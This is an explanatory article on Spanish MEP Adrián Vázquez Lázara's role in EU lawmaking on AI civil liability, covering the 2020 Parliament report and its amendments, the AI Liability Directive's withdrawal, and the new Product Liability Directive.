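# Adrián Vázquez Lázara on AI civil liability and the EU AI Act in the European Parliament

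## Who is Adrián Vázquez Lázara, and what could he decide as chair of the Legal Affairs Committee?

Adrián Vázquez Lázara, born in Madrid in 1982, is a Spanish member of the European Parliament. From February 2020 to June 2024 he chaired its Legal Affairs Committee (JURI), which is responsible for civil law, liability, company law and intellectual property. Much of the European Union's early lawmaking on artificial intelligence dates from those years. In 2020 the committee drafted Parliament's request for a law on who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and he signed amendments to that text. In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. Over the same period Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, negotiated the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems.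 He has since changed party, and in 2026 he worked on a revision of the AI Act for a different political group from the one he belonged to as chair.

### From party staff to committee chair

Vázquez Lázara worked in the European Parliament before he became a member. He studied law at the Complutense University of Madrid, but his degrees are in international relations, from Lindenwood University in Missouri and Warwick in England, according to the World Justice Project's short biography, *Adrián Vázquez Lázara*. He worked for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, NATO and South Korea's trade agency, and advised Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister. He then ran the office of Fernando Maura, a member of the European Parliament for the small centrist party UPyD. From 2015 he was chief of staff to the delegation of Ciudadanos, a Spanish liberal party, and he helped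 negotiate the party's entry into the European liberal family.

Vázquez Lázara stood eighth on the Ciudadanos list in the May 2019 European election and narrowly missed a seat. He entered Parliament on 1 February 2020, after the United Kingdom left the EU and some of its seats were shared out among other countries. The Legal Affairs Committee needed a new chair because Lucy Nethsingha, who was British, had left with the rest of her country's members. *Adrián Vázquez Lázara elected Chair of European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs* (Agence Europe, 2020) reports that the committee chose him by acclamation on 17 February, after declining to support a request from Marie Toussaint, a French Green, for more time to exchange views with him. In a statement published that day by his group, Renew Europe (2020), he promised to work with the other groups with "respect, dialogue and moderation".

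Vázquez Lázara chaired the Legal Affairs Committee from 17 February 2020 to 16 June 2024. IEU Monitoring's *Adrián Vázquez Lázara re-elected as Chair of the Legal Affairs Committee*, which covers his re-election for the second half of the parliamentary term, confirms the start date. Some descriptions date his chairmanship from 2019, when the term began, but he had no seat that year.

Vázquez Lázara became the spokesperson of Ciudadanos in the European Parliament in September 2022 and the party's secretary-general in January 2023, while it was losing most of its voters in Spain. In December 2023 the journalist Jesús González asked him about press reports that the Partido Popular, Spain's main conservative party, might take Ciudadanos members onto its list for the next European election. Vázquez Lázara said he was flattered, he was a liberal, and "we are not conservatives". Three months later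 he argued inside Ciudadanos for a joint list with the Partido Popular. Ciudadanos's Catalan leadership blocked the plan, and he resigned his posts. The leader of the Partido Popular, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, then offered him and other former Ciudadanos officials places on its list. He won re-election in June 2024 from tenth place on that list.

The move took him from Renew Europe, the liberal and centrist group, to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament. On 23 July 2024, the committee chose the Bulgarian liberal Ilhan Kyuchyuk to succeed him, so the post stayed with Renew Europe. Agence Europe's *Ilhan Kyuchyuk succeeds Adrián Vázquez Lázara as Chair of European Parliament’s Committee* reported the choice and by then listed Vázquez Lázara under the EPP.

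He is now vice-chair of the Committee on Constitutional Affairs and a member of Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. His author page at the Spanish magazine Agenda Pública listed both posts in late November 2026, along with a teaching position at the business and law school ESADE. His official European Parliament profile shows that he is still on the Legal Affairs Committee, as an ordinary member, and is a substitute on the Committee on Budgetary Control and the Subcommittee on Human Rights.

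### What a chair decides, and what a rapporteur decides

The chair has less control over the content of laws than the title suggests. Desire Vidal set out the chair's duties in *EU Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs elects Adrián Vázquez as new chair* when Vázquez took over. The chair presides over meetings of the committee and of its coordinators, the members who speak for each political group. The chair also represents the committee inside and outside Parliament, chairs the negotiations it leads on legislation, and has authority over voting procedure and the admissibility of amendments. The chairs of all the committees meet in the Conference of Committee Chairs, which makes recommendations on the work of committees and on disputes over which committee should lead on a file.

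A chair can affect when a committee votes and can keep an amendment from a vote by ruling it inadmissible. But for each file the committee names a rapporteur, who drafts its text and negotiates the wording. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates on the group's behalf. In the final talks with the Council, the chair presides, but the rapporteur still leads Parliament's team. Vázquez Lázara told González in the 2023 interview that he had negotiated many of the files then before the Spanish presidency of the Council. That fits a chair's ordinary duties and does not show that he was the source of any particular clause.

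An ordinary committee meeting, on 17 March 2021, shows how the chair's work differs from the rapporteurs'. According to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 17 mars 2021* (2021), Vázquez Lázara opened the meeting, the committee approved the draft agenda, and he made no announcements. He was not the rapporteur for any of the five matters that followed. Three were texts up for amendment. Antonius Manders of the EPP was rapporteur for a report on companies' liability for environmental damage. Jiří Pospíšil, also of the EPP, had drafted the committee's position on public access to environmental information and justice, and Pascal Durand of Renew Europe had drafted its position on Parliament's right to initiate laws. The members then met behind closed doors to consider two requests to lift a colleague's immunity from prosecution, one with Toussaint of the Greens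 as rapporteur and the other with a Socialist.

The minutes record 20 roll-call votes on the Manders report, all on compromise amendments, which merge competing proposals from several groups. Vázquez Lázara voted for every one, as did the three other Renew Europe members who took part. His was one vote among 23, and the closest result was 17 to 5, so it never decided the outcome. A committee chair also has no casting vote to break ties.

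The chair also signs letters, which readers could easily mistake for his own opinions. On 27 June 2023 he wrote to Cristian-Silviu Buşoi, chair of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, about the Chips Act, a law to support semiconductor production in Europe. The letter is the European Parliament's *Opinion on the legal basis of the Proposal for a regulation* (2023). A legal basis is the treaty article that empowers the EU to pass a given law. Article 173, on industry, forbids the EU to harmonise national laws, while Article 114, on the internal market, exists for that purpose. The Commission had based the Chips Act on both, along with two articles on research. The Council wanted to remove the research articles, and Parliament's negotiators had provisionally agreed. Buşoi's committee asked JURI whether the deletion was sound.

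The letter's reasoning follows the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A law's legal basis depends on its aim and content, judged by objective criteria that a court can review, and the institutions' own view of the aim is not decisive. If a law has one main purpose and another that is incidental, it must rest only on the article for the main purpose. It can rest on several articles only in exceptional cases, when it pursues several inseparable aims and none is secondary to another. The agreed text of the Chips Act mentioned research in several places, but always as a means of building up the industry. Research was therefore incidental, and the two articles could be removed from the legal basis.

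The committee adopted that conclusion by 16 votes to none, with no abstentions. Vázquez Lázara was one of the 16 members present, so he voted for it. He signed the nine-page legal analysis as chair to send the committee's decision to another committee, so his signature is not evidence of what he thought about semiconductors. The same is true of anything he signed as chair about AI.

### Requests, laws and two kinds of liability

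The documents with his name on them differ considerably in legal force. In most fields, only the Commission can propose a law, which Parliament and the Council then amend and adopt together. Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law by adopting a legislative own-initiative report. The report can include a complete draft law, as the 2020 report on AI liability did, but it is not binding. The Commission may propose something quite different, or decline if it gives its reasons.

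Parliament marks the distinction in its file numbers. The Chips Act was 2022/0032(COD), where COD means a proposal on its way to becoming law. INL marks a request for a law, and INI marks an own-initiative report, like the one Manders was drafting, which states a position. An amendment to a COD file may end up binding companies and courts, but an amendment to an INL file only changes a request, so a member who backs a bold clause there runs little risk of seeing it enter into force as written. A committee can also adopt an opinion, a set of amendments that the committee leading on the file can accept or reject. In February 2026 JURI adopted an opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the proposal to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, was the rapporteur, and Vázquez Lázara was the shadow rapporteur for the EPP.

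Most of the 2020 argument was about liability, meaning the duty to compensate someone for harm. Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read scans, the software misses a tumour, and the patient's treatment starts a year late. Under fault-based liability, the hospital owes compensation only if it acted wrongly or carelessly. The patient has to prove that it did, for example that it ignored a known defect or let untrained staff rely on the software, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the hospital can owe compensation even if it did everything properly, but the patient still has to prove the harm and that the missed tumour caused it.

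The choice between these rules matters more than usual with AI because a patient may have no way to find out why the software failed, and the records that would help are likely to be with the hospital or the manufacturer. This is the main argument for strict liability, or for keeping fault as the test while shifting some of the burden of proof onto the defendant. The argument against strict liability is that a hospital that must pay for errors it could not have prevented will pay more for insurance, or may decide not to use a tool that catches more tumours than its doctors do. EU law already had a form of strict liability for producers. The Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 1985 and replaced in 2024, makes them pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, but it does not cover a hospital that merely uses the software. The 2020 report proposed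 new rules to fill that gap, covering whoever runs an AI system. The AI Liability Directive, by contrast, kept fault as the test and tried to make it easier to prove.

Unlike all of these, the AI Act imposes duties that apply before anyone comes to harm. The company that supplies the scan-reading software must assess its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Public authorities can fine a company that fails to comply, but none of that money goes to the patient. Compensation is a matter for liability law, which applies once the harm has happened and someone brings a claim. A breach of the Act's safety duties may help a claimant show fault in court. Still, a politician can consistently want strict safety rules and light liability, or the reverse, so Vázquez Lázara's support for the AI Act is weak evidence of his position on compensation.

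### What the evidence consists of

Vázquez Lázara has said little about AI in public, considering the posts he has held. Parliament's records contain few plenary speeches by him on the subject, and his remarks to the press and at events are scattered. For example, when González asked him for Parliament's main achievements of 2023, he named the AI regulation first, called it key, and said that something so unfamiliar needed limits as soon as possible. In September 2026 he published an article on AI in Agenda Pública. Its summary lists his concerns as employment, the concentration of power, global security and the erosion of attention, and does not include civil liability.

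Most of the detailed evidence is therefore in amendments, nearly all of which he tabled jointly with other members. His signature proves that he was willing to support a particular wording publicly on a particular date, but not that he wrote it or thought of it first. It also doesn't show how much he cared about it, since members and their staff pass drafts around within a group for signature, and a group may table a demand it expects to trade away. An amendment that several Renew Europe members signed may be closer to a group position than to any one signatory's. His words in interviews are better evidence of his opinions, but they tend to be too general to settle a question such as who should bear the burden of proof.

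His change of group in 2024 makes it harder to separate his own views from his group's. In 2020 he signed amendments as a member of Renew Europe, and in 2026 he negotiated for the EPP as a shadow rapporteur, whose job is to defend the group's line. If the later texts are easier on companies than the earlier ones, he may have changed his mind, or he may have been representing a different group's position.

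## What changes did he back in Parliament's 2020 report on civil liability for AI?

In May 2020, Vázquez Lázara appears to have signed amendments to the liability report with Renew Europe colleagues. The amendments gave people harmed by AI more companies to sue, more kinds of harm to claim for, and a right to help from the manufacturer, but they also cut the most that one badly injured person could recover from EUR 10 million to EUR 2 million. Parliament's final text contains most of these changes, though other members also contributed to it.

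### The scheme in Voss's draft

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the EPP, was the committee's rapporteur. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, Voss (2020) argued that existing law mostly worked. A victim could already sue the maker of a defective product under the Product Liability Directive, or a hacker under ordinary national law. Voss saw a gap in claims against the "deployer", meaning the person who decides to use an AI system, controls its risk and benefits from running it. Someone hit by a delivery drone has no contract with the company that flies it, and has little hope of proving the company was careless if nobody can work out why the drone crashed.

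Voss's draft regulation, dated 4 May 2020, sorted cases by whether the AI system was listed in its annex, which had five entries: drones, vehicles that can drive themselves without a person ready to take over, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. The Commission was to review the list every six months and could change it without a new law.

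The deployer of a listed system was strictly liable. It could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted on its own, and the only general excuse was force majeure, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control. Voss compared the deployer's position to that of a car or pet owner. As with a car, the deployer had to carry enough liability insurance to cover the maximum compensation, which was EUR 10 million for death and injury and EUR 2 million for damage to property. Both figures were totals for everyone harmed by a single operation of the system, and if the claims came to more, each victim's compensation was reduced in proportion.

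For every other AI system, liability still depended on fault, but the deployer had to prove that it was not at fault. The hospital whose software misses a tumour would probably have been in this category. Voss's list had no medical software on it, and he gave hospital surgery as an example of a use unlike the high-risk ones, because the people exposed to it are known and have usually agreed to it. Once the patient had proved that the missed tumour caused the harm, the hospital would have had to show that it chose suitable software, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed every update. National law, rather than the regulation, would have set the amount of compensation.

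Voss also proposed that courts presume that a deployer had chosen a system carefully if it was certified, and had maintained it carefully if the deployer had installed all the updates. A hospital with certified software and good records could therefore have rebutted the presumption of fault fairly easily.

### The 81 amendments

Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, has the text of the Renew Europe changes in *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Nart was another Spanish member of Renew Europe. The site's count of amendments to this report for Vázquez Lázara is also 81, so the two men very likely signed the same package. Parliament's own amendment documents, PE652.460 and PE652.518, record who signed what. Three of the amendments also appear, dated 28 May 2020, in Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2020/2014(INL)* (2020), so at least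 some of the package had other signatories. Hahn, a German liberal, was drafting the consumer protection committee's opinion on the same report.

The signatories wanted to change less than the total of 81 amendments suggests, since around thirty appear to do little more than replace "deployer" with "operator" in one clause after another. Parltrack prints deleted and added words together, so an amendment that only removes words looks the same as the draft. A comparison with Voss's text supports the changes described below, except where there is doubt.

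The amendments defined the new term, "operator", as anyone who exercises "a degree of control" over a risk connected with the system and benefits from its operation. An operator no longer had to be the person who decided to use the system. The signatories wanted the term to cover both frontend operators, which put the system to use, such as a firm running driverless taxis, and backend operators, which keep shaping the technology, for example by supplying the taxis with data and software updates. Voss had left backend operators out of his regulation and wanted the law to treat them as producers, so a victim would have had to prove a defect to make them pay. Under the amendments, a backend operator that was not legally a producer would face the same strict liability as the taxi firm.

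The signatories were less clear about what happens when there is more than one operator. One amendment made all the operators jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the operators would then divide it according to how much control each had. Another placed strict liability on whichever operator had the most control. The two rules conflict, and the second would be bad for victims, who would have to work out which operator had the most control before they knew whom to sue.

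Voss had defined a high-risk system as one that could cause significant harm in a way that was "random and impossible to predict in advance". Read literally, that test is very hard to meet, because anyone can predict that some driverless cars will crash, even if nobody can say which ones. Under the amendments, the test was whether the harm went beyond what people could reasonably expect from the system's intended use, which is easier to meet. The effect would have been limited, because strict liability still depended on the list of high-risk systems, which none of the 81 amendments changed.

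**Immaterial damage.** The draft covered harm to life, health, physical integrity and property. Voss accepted that AI could also harm personal rights, but thought that discrimination and consumer law dealt with that better. The signatories added "significant immaterial damage", meaning a noticeable and objectively understandable injury to someone's personal interests that also caused a substantial economic loss. A freelancer who lost most of her clients after an AI system wrongly labelled her a fraudster might qualify, but someone who suffered only distress would not. Since drones and robots seldom cause such harm, the addition would have mattered most for systems not on the list, where victims had the presumption of fault but not strict liability.

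Voss's draft let deployers ask the producer for help in proving they were not at fault, but gave victims no similar right. The amendments extended the right to victims and changed its purpose to identifying who was liable. In the hospital case, the patient as well as the hospital could have asked the software company why the tumour was missed. This may be the most useful change in the package for systems where liability depends on fault, because the patient would otherwise have to answer the hospital's evidence with none of her own.

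Both texts made insurance compulsory for high-risk systems and rejected a publicly funded European compensation fund. Voss was confident that insurers would develop suitable policies, but the Renew signatories were less sure. They argued that insurers had little data on AI accidents and, if left alone, would probably sell one standard policy at a high price, which would push operators towards the cheapest cover instead of the best. They wanted the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies.

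The amendments called for a "strictly proportionate approach" to small companies and start-ups, and for a study of how any new rules would affect them, but did not exempt them or set a lower cap for them. The concern for small firms appears only in the resolution's statements of principle and in the draft law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without imposing duties. The same passages state that victims need "full compensation", which is hard to reconcile with a cap of EUR 2 million.

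Victims stood to gain from the wider definition of operator, the looser test for high risk, the cover for immaterial damage and the producer's duty to help. Businesses stood to gain from the lower caps and the attention to small firms. The insurance proposal could have served both, since a claim is of little use to a victim if the operator has no insurance and no money. The new definition of operator would also have affected businesses differently. A small company that rented a delivery robot could have shared the cost of a claim with the technology company behind the robot, which would have taken on a new liability.

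### Draft, amendments and final text

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* on 20 October 2020. The table compares it with the two earlier texts.

| | Voss's draft | Renew amendments | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The deployer, who decides on the use, controls the risk and benefits | The operator, frontend or backend, who has a degree of control over the risk | Frontend and backend operators, unless the Product Liability Directive already covers the backend operator |
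| Test for high risk | Harm is random and impossible to predict | Harm is random and beyond what one can reasonably expect from the intended use | Harm is random and beyond what one can reasonably expect |
| List of high-risk systems | Five entries | No change | Blank |
| Immaterial damage | Not covered | Covered if significant, with a substantial economic loss | Covered if significant, with a verifiable economic loss above a threshold |
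| Cap for death or injury | EUR 10 million for all victims together | EUR 2 million, apparently for each victim | EUR 2 million for each victim, but with a conflicting rule on totals |
| Cap for property damage | EUR 2 million for all victims together | EUR 1 million, also covering immaterial damage | EUR 1 million, also covering immaterial damage |
| Insurance for high-risk systems | Compulsory; the market develops the policies | Compulsory; the Commission works with insurers | Compulsory for both kinds of operator; the Commission works with insurers |
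| Whom the producer must help | The deployer | The operator and the victim | The operator and the victim |
| First review of the law | After five years | After three years | After three years |
| Payment on one EUR 3 million injury claim | EUR 3 million | EUR 2 million | EUR 2 million |

Voss had named the systems that would carry strict liability. Parliament instead settled on criteria and left the list blank, to be filled in during the later legislative process. This was a significant change, because a company reading the adopted text could not have told whether its product would be subject to strict liability.

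### A EUR 3 million injury

Suppose driverless vehicles are on the list and a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, whose medical costs and lost earnings come to EUR 3 million. Under Voss's draft, the pedestrian recovers all of it, because the claim is below the EUR 10 million limit. Under the amendments and the adopted resolution, the operator pays EUR 2 million. To recover the last million, the pedestrian would need some other claim, for example against the manufacturer if the taxi was defective. For claims against manufacturers, the 1985 Product Liability Directive let countries cap a producer's total liability, but at no less than EUR 70 million, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *New Product Liability Directive* (2023).

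Voss set a lower ceiling than that directive does because his regulation dealt with one operation of one system, whereas a defect can affect a whole product line. That explains why the ceiling should be below EUR 70 million, but not why the Renew amendments would cut it from EUR 10 million to EUR 2 million. Parltrack's list of the amendments includes no explanation for the cut.

When an accident has several victims, the later text can provide more compensation than the draft. If the taxi runs into a bus queue and injures eight people, each with a claim of EUR 3 million, they would share EUR 10 million under the draft, or EUR 1.25 million each. If the later text's lower cap applies to each person separately, they would get EUR 2 million each, or EUR 16 million in all. For claims of this size, total compensation would be higher under the draft with up to four victims, equal with five, and higher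 under the later text with six or more. An insurer might well have preferred Voss's draft, because it put a fixed limit on the cost of an accident.

It is not certain whether the lower cap applied to each person. One Renew amendment tied the cap to the damage of "a single person". Another, which Parltrack shows as blank, probably deleted Voss's rule for sharing a fixed total among the victims. The adopted resolution also sets its cap for "an affected person", but it kept the sharing rule, which reduces everyone's payment to keep the total within the cap. Applied literally, that rule would leave the eight people in the queue with EUR 250,000 each. The drafters probably overlooked the contradiction when they changed the cap, and a real law would have had to resolve it.

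Strict liability makes a case easier to win but, oddly, also limits compensation. For systems outside the list, national law sets the amount and may impose no cap. A pedestrian with the same EUR 3 million injury from an unlisted system could therefore recover the full sum if the operator failed to disprove fault.

### How much of the result belongs to the amendments

The adopted resolution keeps some of the Renew wording almost unchanged. Its definition of a frontend operator is nearly the same as the amendments' definition of an operator, and its paragraph on the insurance market closely follows theirs. Parliament dropped other parts of what the signatories wanted. They had proposed putting strict liability on the operator with the most control, but the final text makes operators jointly and severally liable, with shares that depend on control. Parliament also dropped a proposal that an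 expert committee should only inform the Commission about the list of high-risk systems, where Voss had wanted the two to cooperate closely.

Similar wording does not show that these amendments caused the change. Parltrack lists 588 amendments to the report and to other committees' opinions on it, and wording from members of other groups also appears in the resolution. The resolution's demand for prior consultation with national governments closely follows a text in Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2014(INL)*; Złotowski is a Polish conservative. A phrase about confidence in the safety and reliability of products matches one in Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Daniel BUDA related to 2020/2014(INL)*, and Buda belonged to Voss's own political group. The central idea predated all the amendments. In November 2019, an expert group advising the Commission proposed strict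 liability for operators, divided them into frontend and backend, and wanted the one with more control to be liable. Voss cited the expert group's report in his draft, so he had access to the same material.

The rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs negotiated the changes. Parltrack lists Liesje Schreinemacher, a Dutch liberal, as Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur. If the Renew amendments moved Voss, she was probably the one who pressed for them. Agence Europe reported that the committee approved a set of compromise amendments before it passed the whole report, so the final wording can't be credited to any one group. Vázquez Lázara chaired the committee throughout, but he backed these changes by signing as an ordinary member.

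Parliament adopted the resolution, a non-binding request, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. A majority that large shows that nearly every group found the compromise acceptable, but it is weak evidence of support for any one clause.

### Is the operator the right person to sue?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a later study that the committee requested, supported the scheme's strict liability for high-risk systems but recommended a single responsible operator instead of the separate frontend and backend operators that the Renew amendments had promoted. With two operators, both have to buy insurance against the same accident. After one has paid, they can go to court over which of them controlled the risk, and the system's opacity makes that as hard for them to establish as it would have been for the victim.

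The adopted text addresses this with joint and several liability. The pedestrian can claim the full amount from the taxi firm, up to the cap, without knowing who wrote the last software update. This protects the victim well, but it does nothing about the duplicated insurance or the second lawsuit. Those costs would fall hardest on the small firms that the amendments were meant to spare.

A related objection is that the scheme puts the main burden on the wrong business. Liability is supposed to encourage care, but a taxi firm can do little to make its cars drive better beyond maintaining them and installing updates, because the manufacturer decides how they behave. Voss replied that the deployer chooses to expose the public to the risk, profits from it, and is usually the first party a victim can identify. His draft and the adopted text also let an operator that has paid recover the money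 from the producer of a defective system. But the operator would first have to prove the defect, so the taxi firm and its insurer would bear the cost of an accident nobody can explain. Including backend operators partly addressed the objection by extending liability to some of the companies that shape how a system behaves after it is sold.

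## What became of the AI Liability Directive in his committee?

The Legal Affairs Committee had the AI Liability Directive before it for three years and never voted on its content. Vázquez Lázara chaired the committee for the first 20 months, most of which it spent waiting for the AI Act. He was an ordinary member by the time the Commission withdrew the proposal. He appears to have made no public statement about the proposal and tabled no amendments.

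### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published the proposal on 28 September 2022 to help people who sue under national fault-based rules. Under it, courts could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a claimant had to show that the claim was plausible but could ask for the evidence before suing. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption of causality. Once the claimant had proved the defendant's fault, the court could presume that this fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, and the defendant could try to prove otherwise.

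Suppose the hospital's software missed a tumour after the hospital fed it blurred scans, against the supplier's instructions. The patient may be able to prove that the hospital did this, but she probably can't prove that the blurring made the software miss the tumour, because nobody can trace how it reached its result. The presumption would have supplied that causal link. She would still have had to prove that the hospital broke the instructions and that the late diagnosis harmed her.

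In 2020, Parliament had asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, and a presumption of fault against operators of all other AI systems. The Commission proposed none of these. If a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian and nobody could find anything wrong with how the taxi firm had run it, the firm would have paid under Parliament's scheme but not under the Commission's. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an updated version of the proposal, describes a staged approach, starting with "minimally invasive" measures that dealt only with proof. The Commission would consider stricter measures later.

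The Commission went further than Parliament in one respect. Its rules covered any type of damage and any type of victim, including companies, and set no cap. A pedestrian with a EUR 3 million injury who could prove fault might have recovered the whole sum, whereas Parliament's scheme would have capped compensation at EUR 2 million.

The proposal left the definitions of fault, causation and damage to national law, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* points out, and its supporters never really dealt with this weakness. With an opaque medical system, it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault, and a presumption that depends on proven fault doesn't help a patient who can't prove it. The main exception was that if a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, the court could presume that it had breached its duty of care.

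### Waiting for the AI Act

The Legal Affairs Committee led Parliament's work on the directive and again made Axel Voss its rapporteur. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) recorded that by February 2023 academics and interest groups were questioning whether the proposal was effective, whether it would hold back innovation, and how it fitted with national law and the unfinished AI Act. The unfinished Act was a practical obstacle because the proposal took from it the definition of a high-risk system and many of the duties whose breach would count as fault. Nobody could settle the proposal's wording while the Act was still changing.

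Parliament suspended work on the directive until the AI Act was adopted, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's tracking page for the file. The Act was formally signed on 13 June 2024, as MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* notes, three days before Vázquez Lázara's chairmanship ended. There is no public evidence that the pause was his idea.

The pause also explains why Parltrack lists no amendments by him on this file. Members normally table amendments after the rapporteur has published a draft report, and Voss did not plan to publish his until 4 June 2025. While Vázquez Lázara was chair, the committee had no draft to amend, so his lack of amendments doesn't mean he was indifferent to the proposal.

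The committee commissioned one substantial piece of work in this period, a second opinion on the Commission's impact assessment. Philipp Hacker, an outside expert, wrote it, and Parliament's research service published it on 19 September 2024. The published abstract attributes the request to the committee without naming a member. The request almost certainly dates from Vázquez Lázara's time as chair, because the newly elected committee did not choose his successor until 23 July, less than two months before publication. Vázquez Lázara does not seem to have commented on the results.

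Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, found that the Commission had not explored all the policy options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. He recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability. He also advised replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state instead of through national laws that often differ.

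### The new Product Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a new Product Liability Directive alongside the AI Liability Directive, and Parliament dealt with the product directive much faster. The Legal Affairs Committee shared the file with the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. Pascal Arimont, a Belgian member of the EPP, and Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian member of Renew Europe, were the rapporteurs. On 9 October 2023 the two committees adopted their negotiating position by 33 votes to 2.

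Vázquez Lázara chaired one of the two committees but did not vote. The roll call published by the European Parliament (2023) lists all 35 voters, and he is not among them or on the list of members present. Jordi Cañas, a fellow member of Ciudadanos, voted in favour. Parltrack's *Liability for defective products* does not list Vázquez Lázara among the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs. Members miss votes for many reasons, so his absence is weak evidence of his opinion of the law.

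The most important change for AI was that the committees' text counted software as a product, whether it ran on a device, in the cloud or as an online service. The 1985 directive had left this unclear. The text also treated the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A manufacturer could be liable for a defect caused by an update or by the lack of a needed safety update. Free and open-source software was exempt unless the supplier charged for it or took personal data in return and used that data for anything other than improving the software. A company that built such software into a commercial product could still be liable for defects in the software.

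Arimont and Botoş wrote that they opposed a general reversal of the burden of proof. They wanted courts to presume a defect case by case, where one was highly likely, and to be able to order disclosure of evidence. Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* made the rules sound stricter than they were, reporting that the burden of proof would fall on the defendant for complex products such as AI systems.

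The patient with the missed tumour would be better off under the new law, because it clearly covers the software company. It would not cover the hospital unless the hospital had substantially modified the software. The freelancer wrongly labelled a fraudster would gain nothing, because the law covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and lost data, but not a loss of income on its own. Both women would have to rely on national fault-based law for whatever the new law does not cover, and the AI Liability Directive was supposed to help with those claims.

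Parliament approved the law in plenary by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. It became Directive (EU) 2024/2853 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new law did not yet apply to any products during the argument over whether it had made the AI Liability Directive unnecessary.

### The withdrawal

The technology industry made that argument early. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association, called the proposal "simply not needed" now that product liability covered software. She said many member states were questioning it too.

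The Internal Market Committee, which was preparing an opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee, debated the proposal on 28 January 2025. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported that the committee's rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski, wanted to see the full effect of the new product law before adding another. Svenja Hahn of Renew Europe called the directive "profoundly unnecessary" and said many stakeholders had told her that existing law covered every known case. In 2020 she had signed some of the same liability amendments as Vázquez Lázara's Renew colleagues. She may not have changed her mind, since the new product law did not exist then, but the 2020 signatures are evidently not reliable evidence of what members wanted five years later. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive. Voss defended it as a way to bring 27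 national liability laws together, but said he would consider dropping it if it added no value.

Two weeks later, on 11 February, the Commission listed the proposal among its planned withdrawals because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The Commission left open whether it would propose something else. Its view that no agreement would be reached was a prediction, since national governments had held only preliminary discussions and Parliament did not expect to vote in plenary until early 2026. Members of the Legal Affairs Committee questioned Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, about the decision at length that spring. Agence Europe covered the exchange under the headline *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

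The Internal Market Committee, by contrast, voted 32 to 15 on 20 May 2025 for an opinion that rejected the proposal and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to do the same. The vote made a plenary majority for the directive look less likely. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October.

Hahn's claim about existing law is true in the sense that national fault-based law can in principle reach almost any harm, including the freelancer's. But the Commission had argued that victims would struggle to identify who was liable and prove it, and that the cost might deter them from suing at all. It had never argued that such claims were legally impossible. Because abandoned claims produce no judgments, a shortage of known cases would fit either Hahn's account or the Commission's.

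Supporters of the directive also argued that it would be good for business. Nannini, in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, contends that the withdrawal complicates the law by leaving companies facing 27 national regimes. Lagodinsky (2025), a Green member of the Legal Affairs Committee, argued in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* that the decision would hurt both competitiveness and consumers. The Commission had once agreed that the directive would help business. In a 2020 survey, companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability more often than any other external obstacle (43%). A study for the Commission estimated that common rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%.

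These arguments support common liability rules more than they support this directive, which would have left 27 definitions of fault in place. A single strict liability rule would do more to make the law uniform, which is partly why Bertolini favoured one for high-risk systems in the July 2025 study. By then the committee had received two expert studies in favour of going further than the Commission's proposal, but the Commission was preparing to drop it.

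### The vote not to sue

Parliament could still have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal. On 3 December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against doing so, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025).

How Vázquez Lázara voted on the lawsuit is not public, but he was at the meeting and very probably took part. The committee voted behind closed doors during a half-hour voting session, and the minutes give only the totals, 20 to 2 with one abstention. They do include five roll calls from the same session, and he voted in all five. At most 24 members took part in any of those votes, and 23 voted on the lawsuit, so few of the members present can have skipped it. One of the five, on the legal basis of a report about innovative companies, had the same totals as the lawsuit vote. He voted in favour there, but the matching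 totals do not show that the same members voted the same way on the lawsuit.

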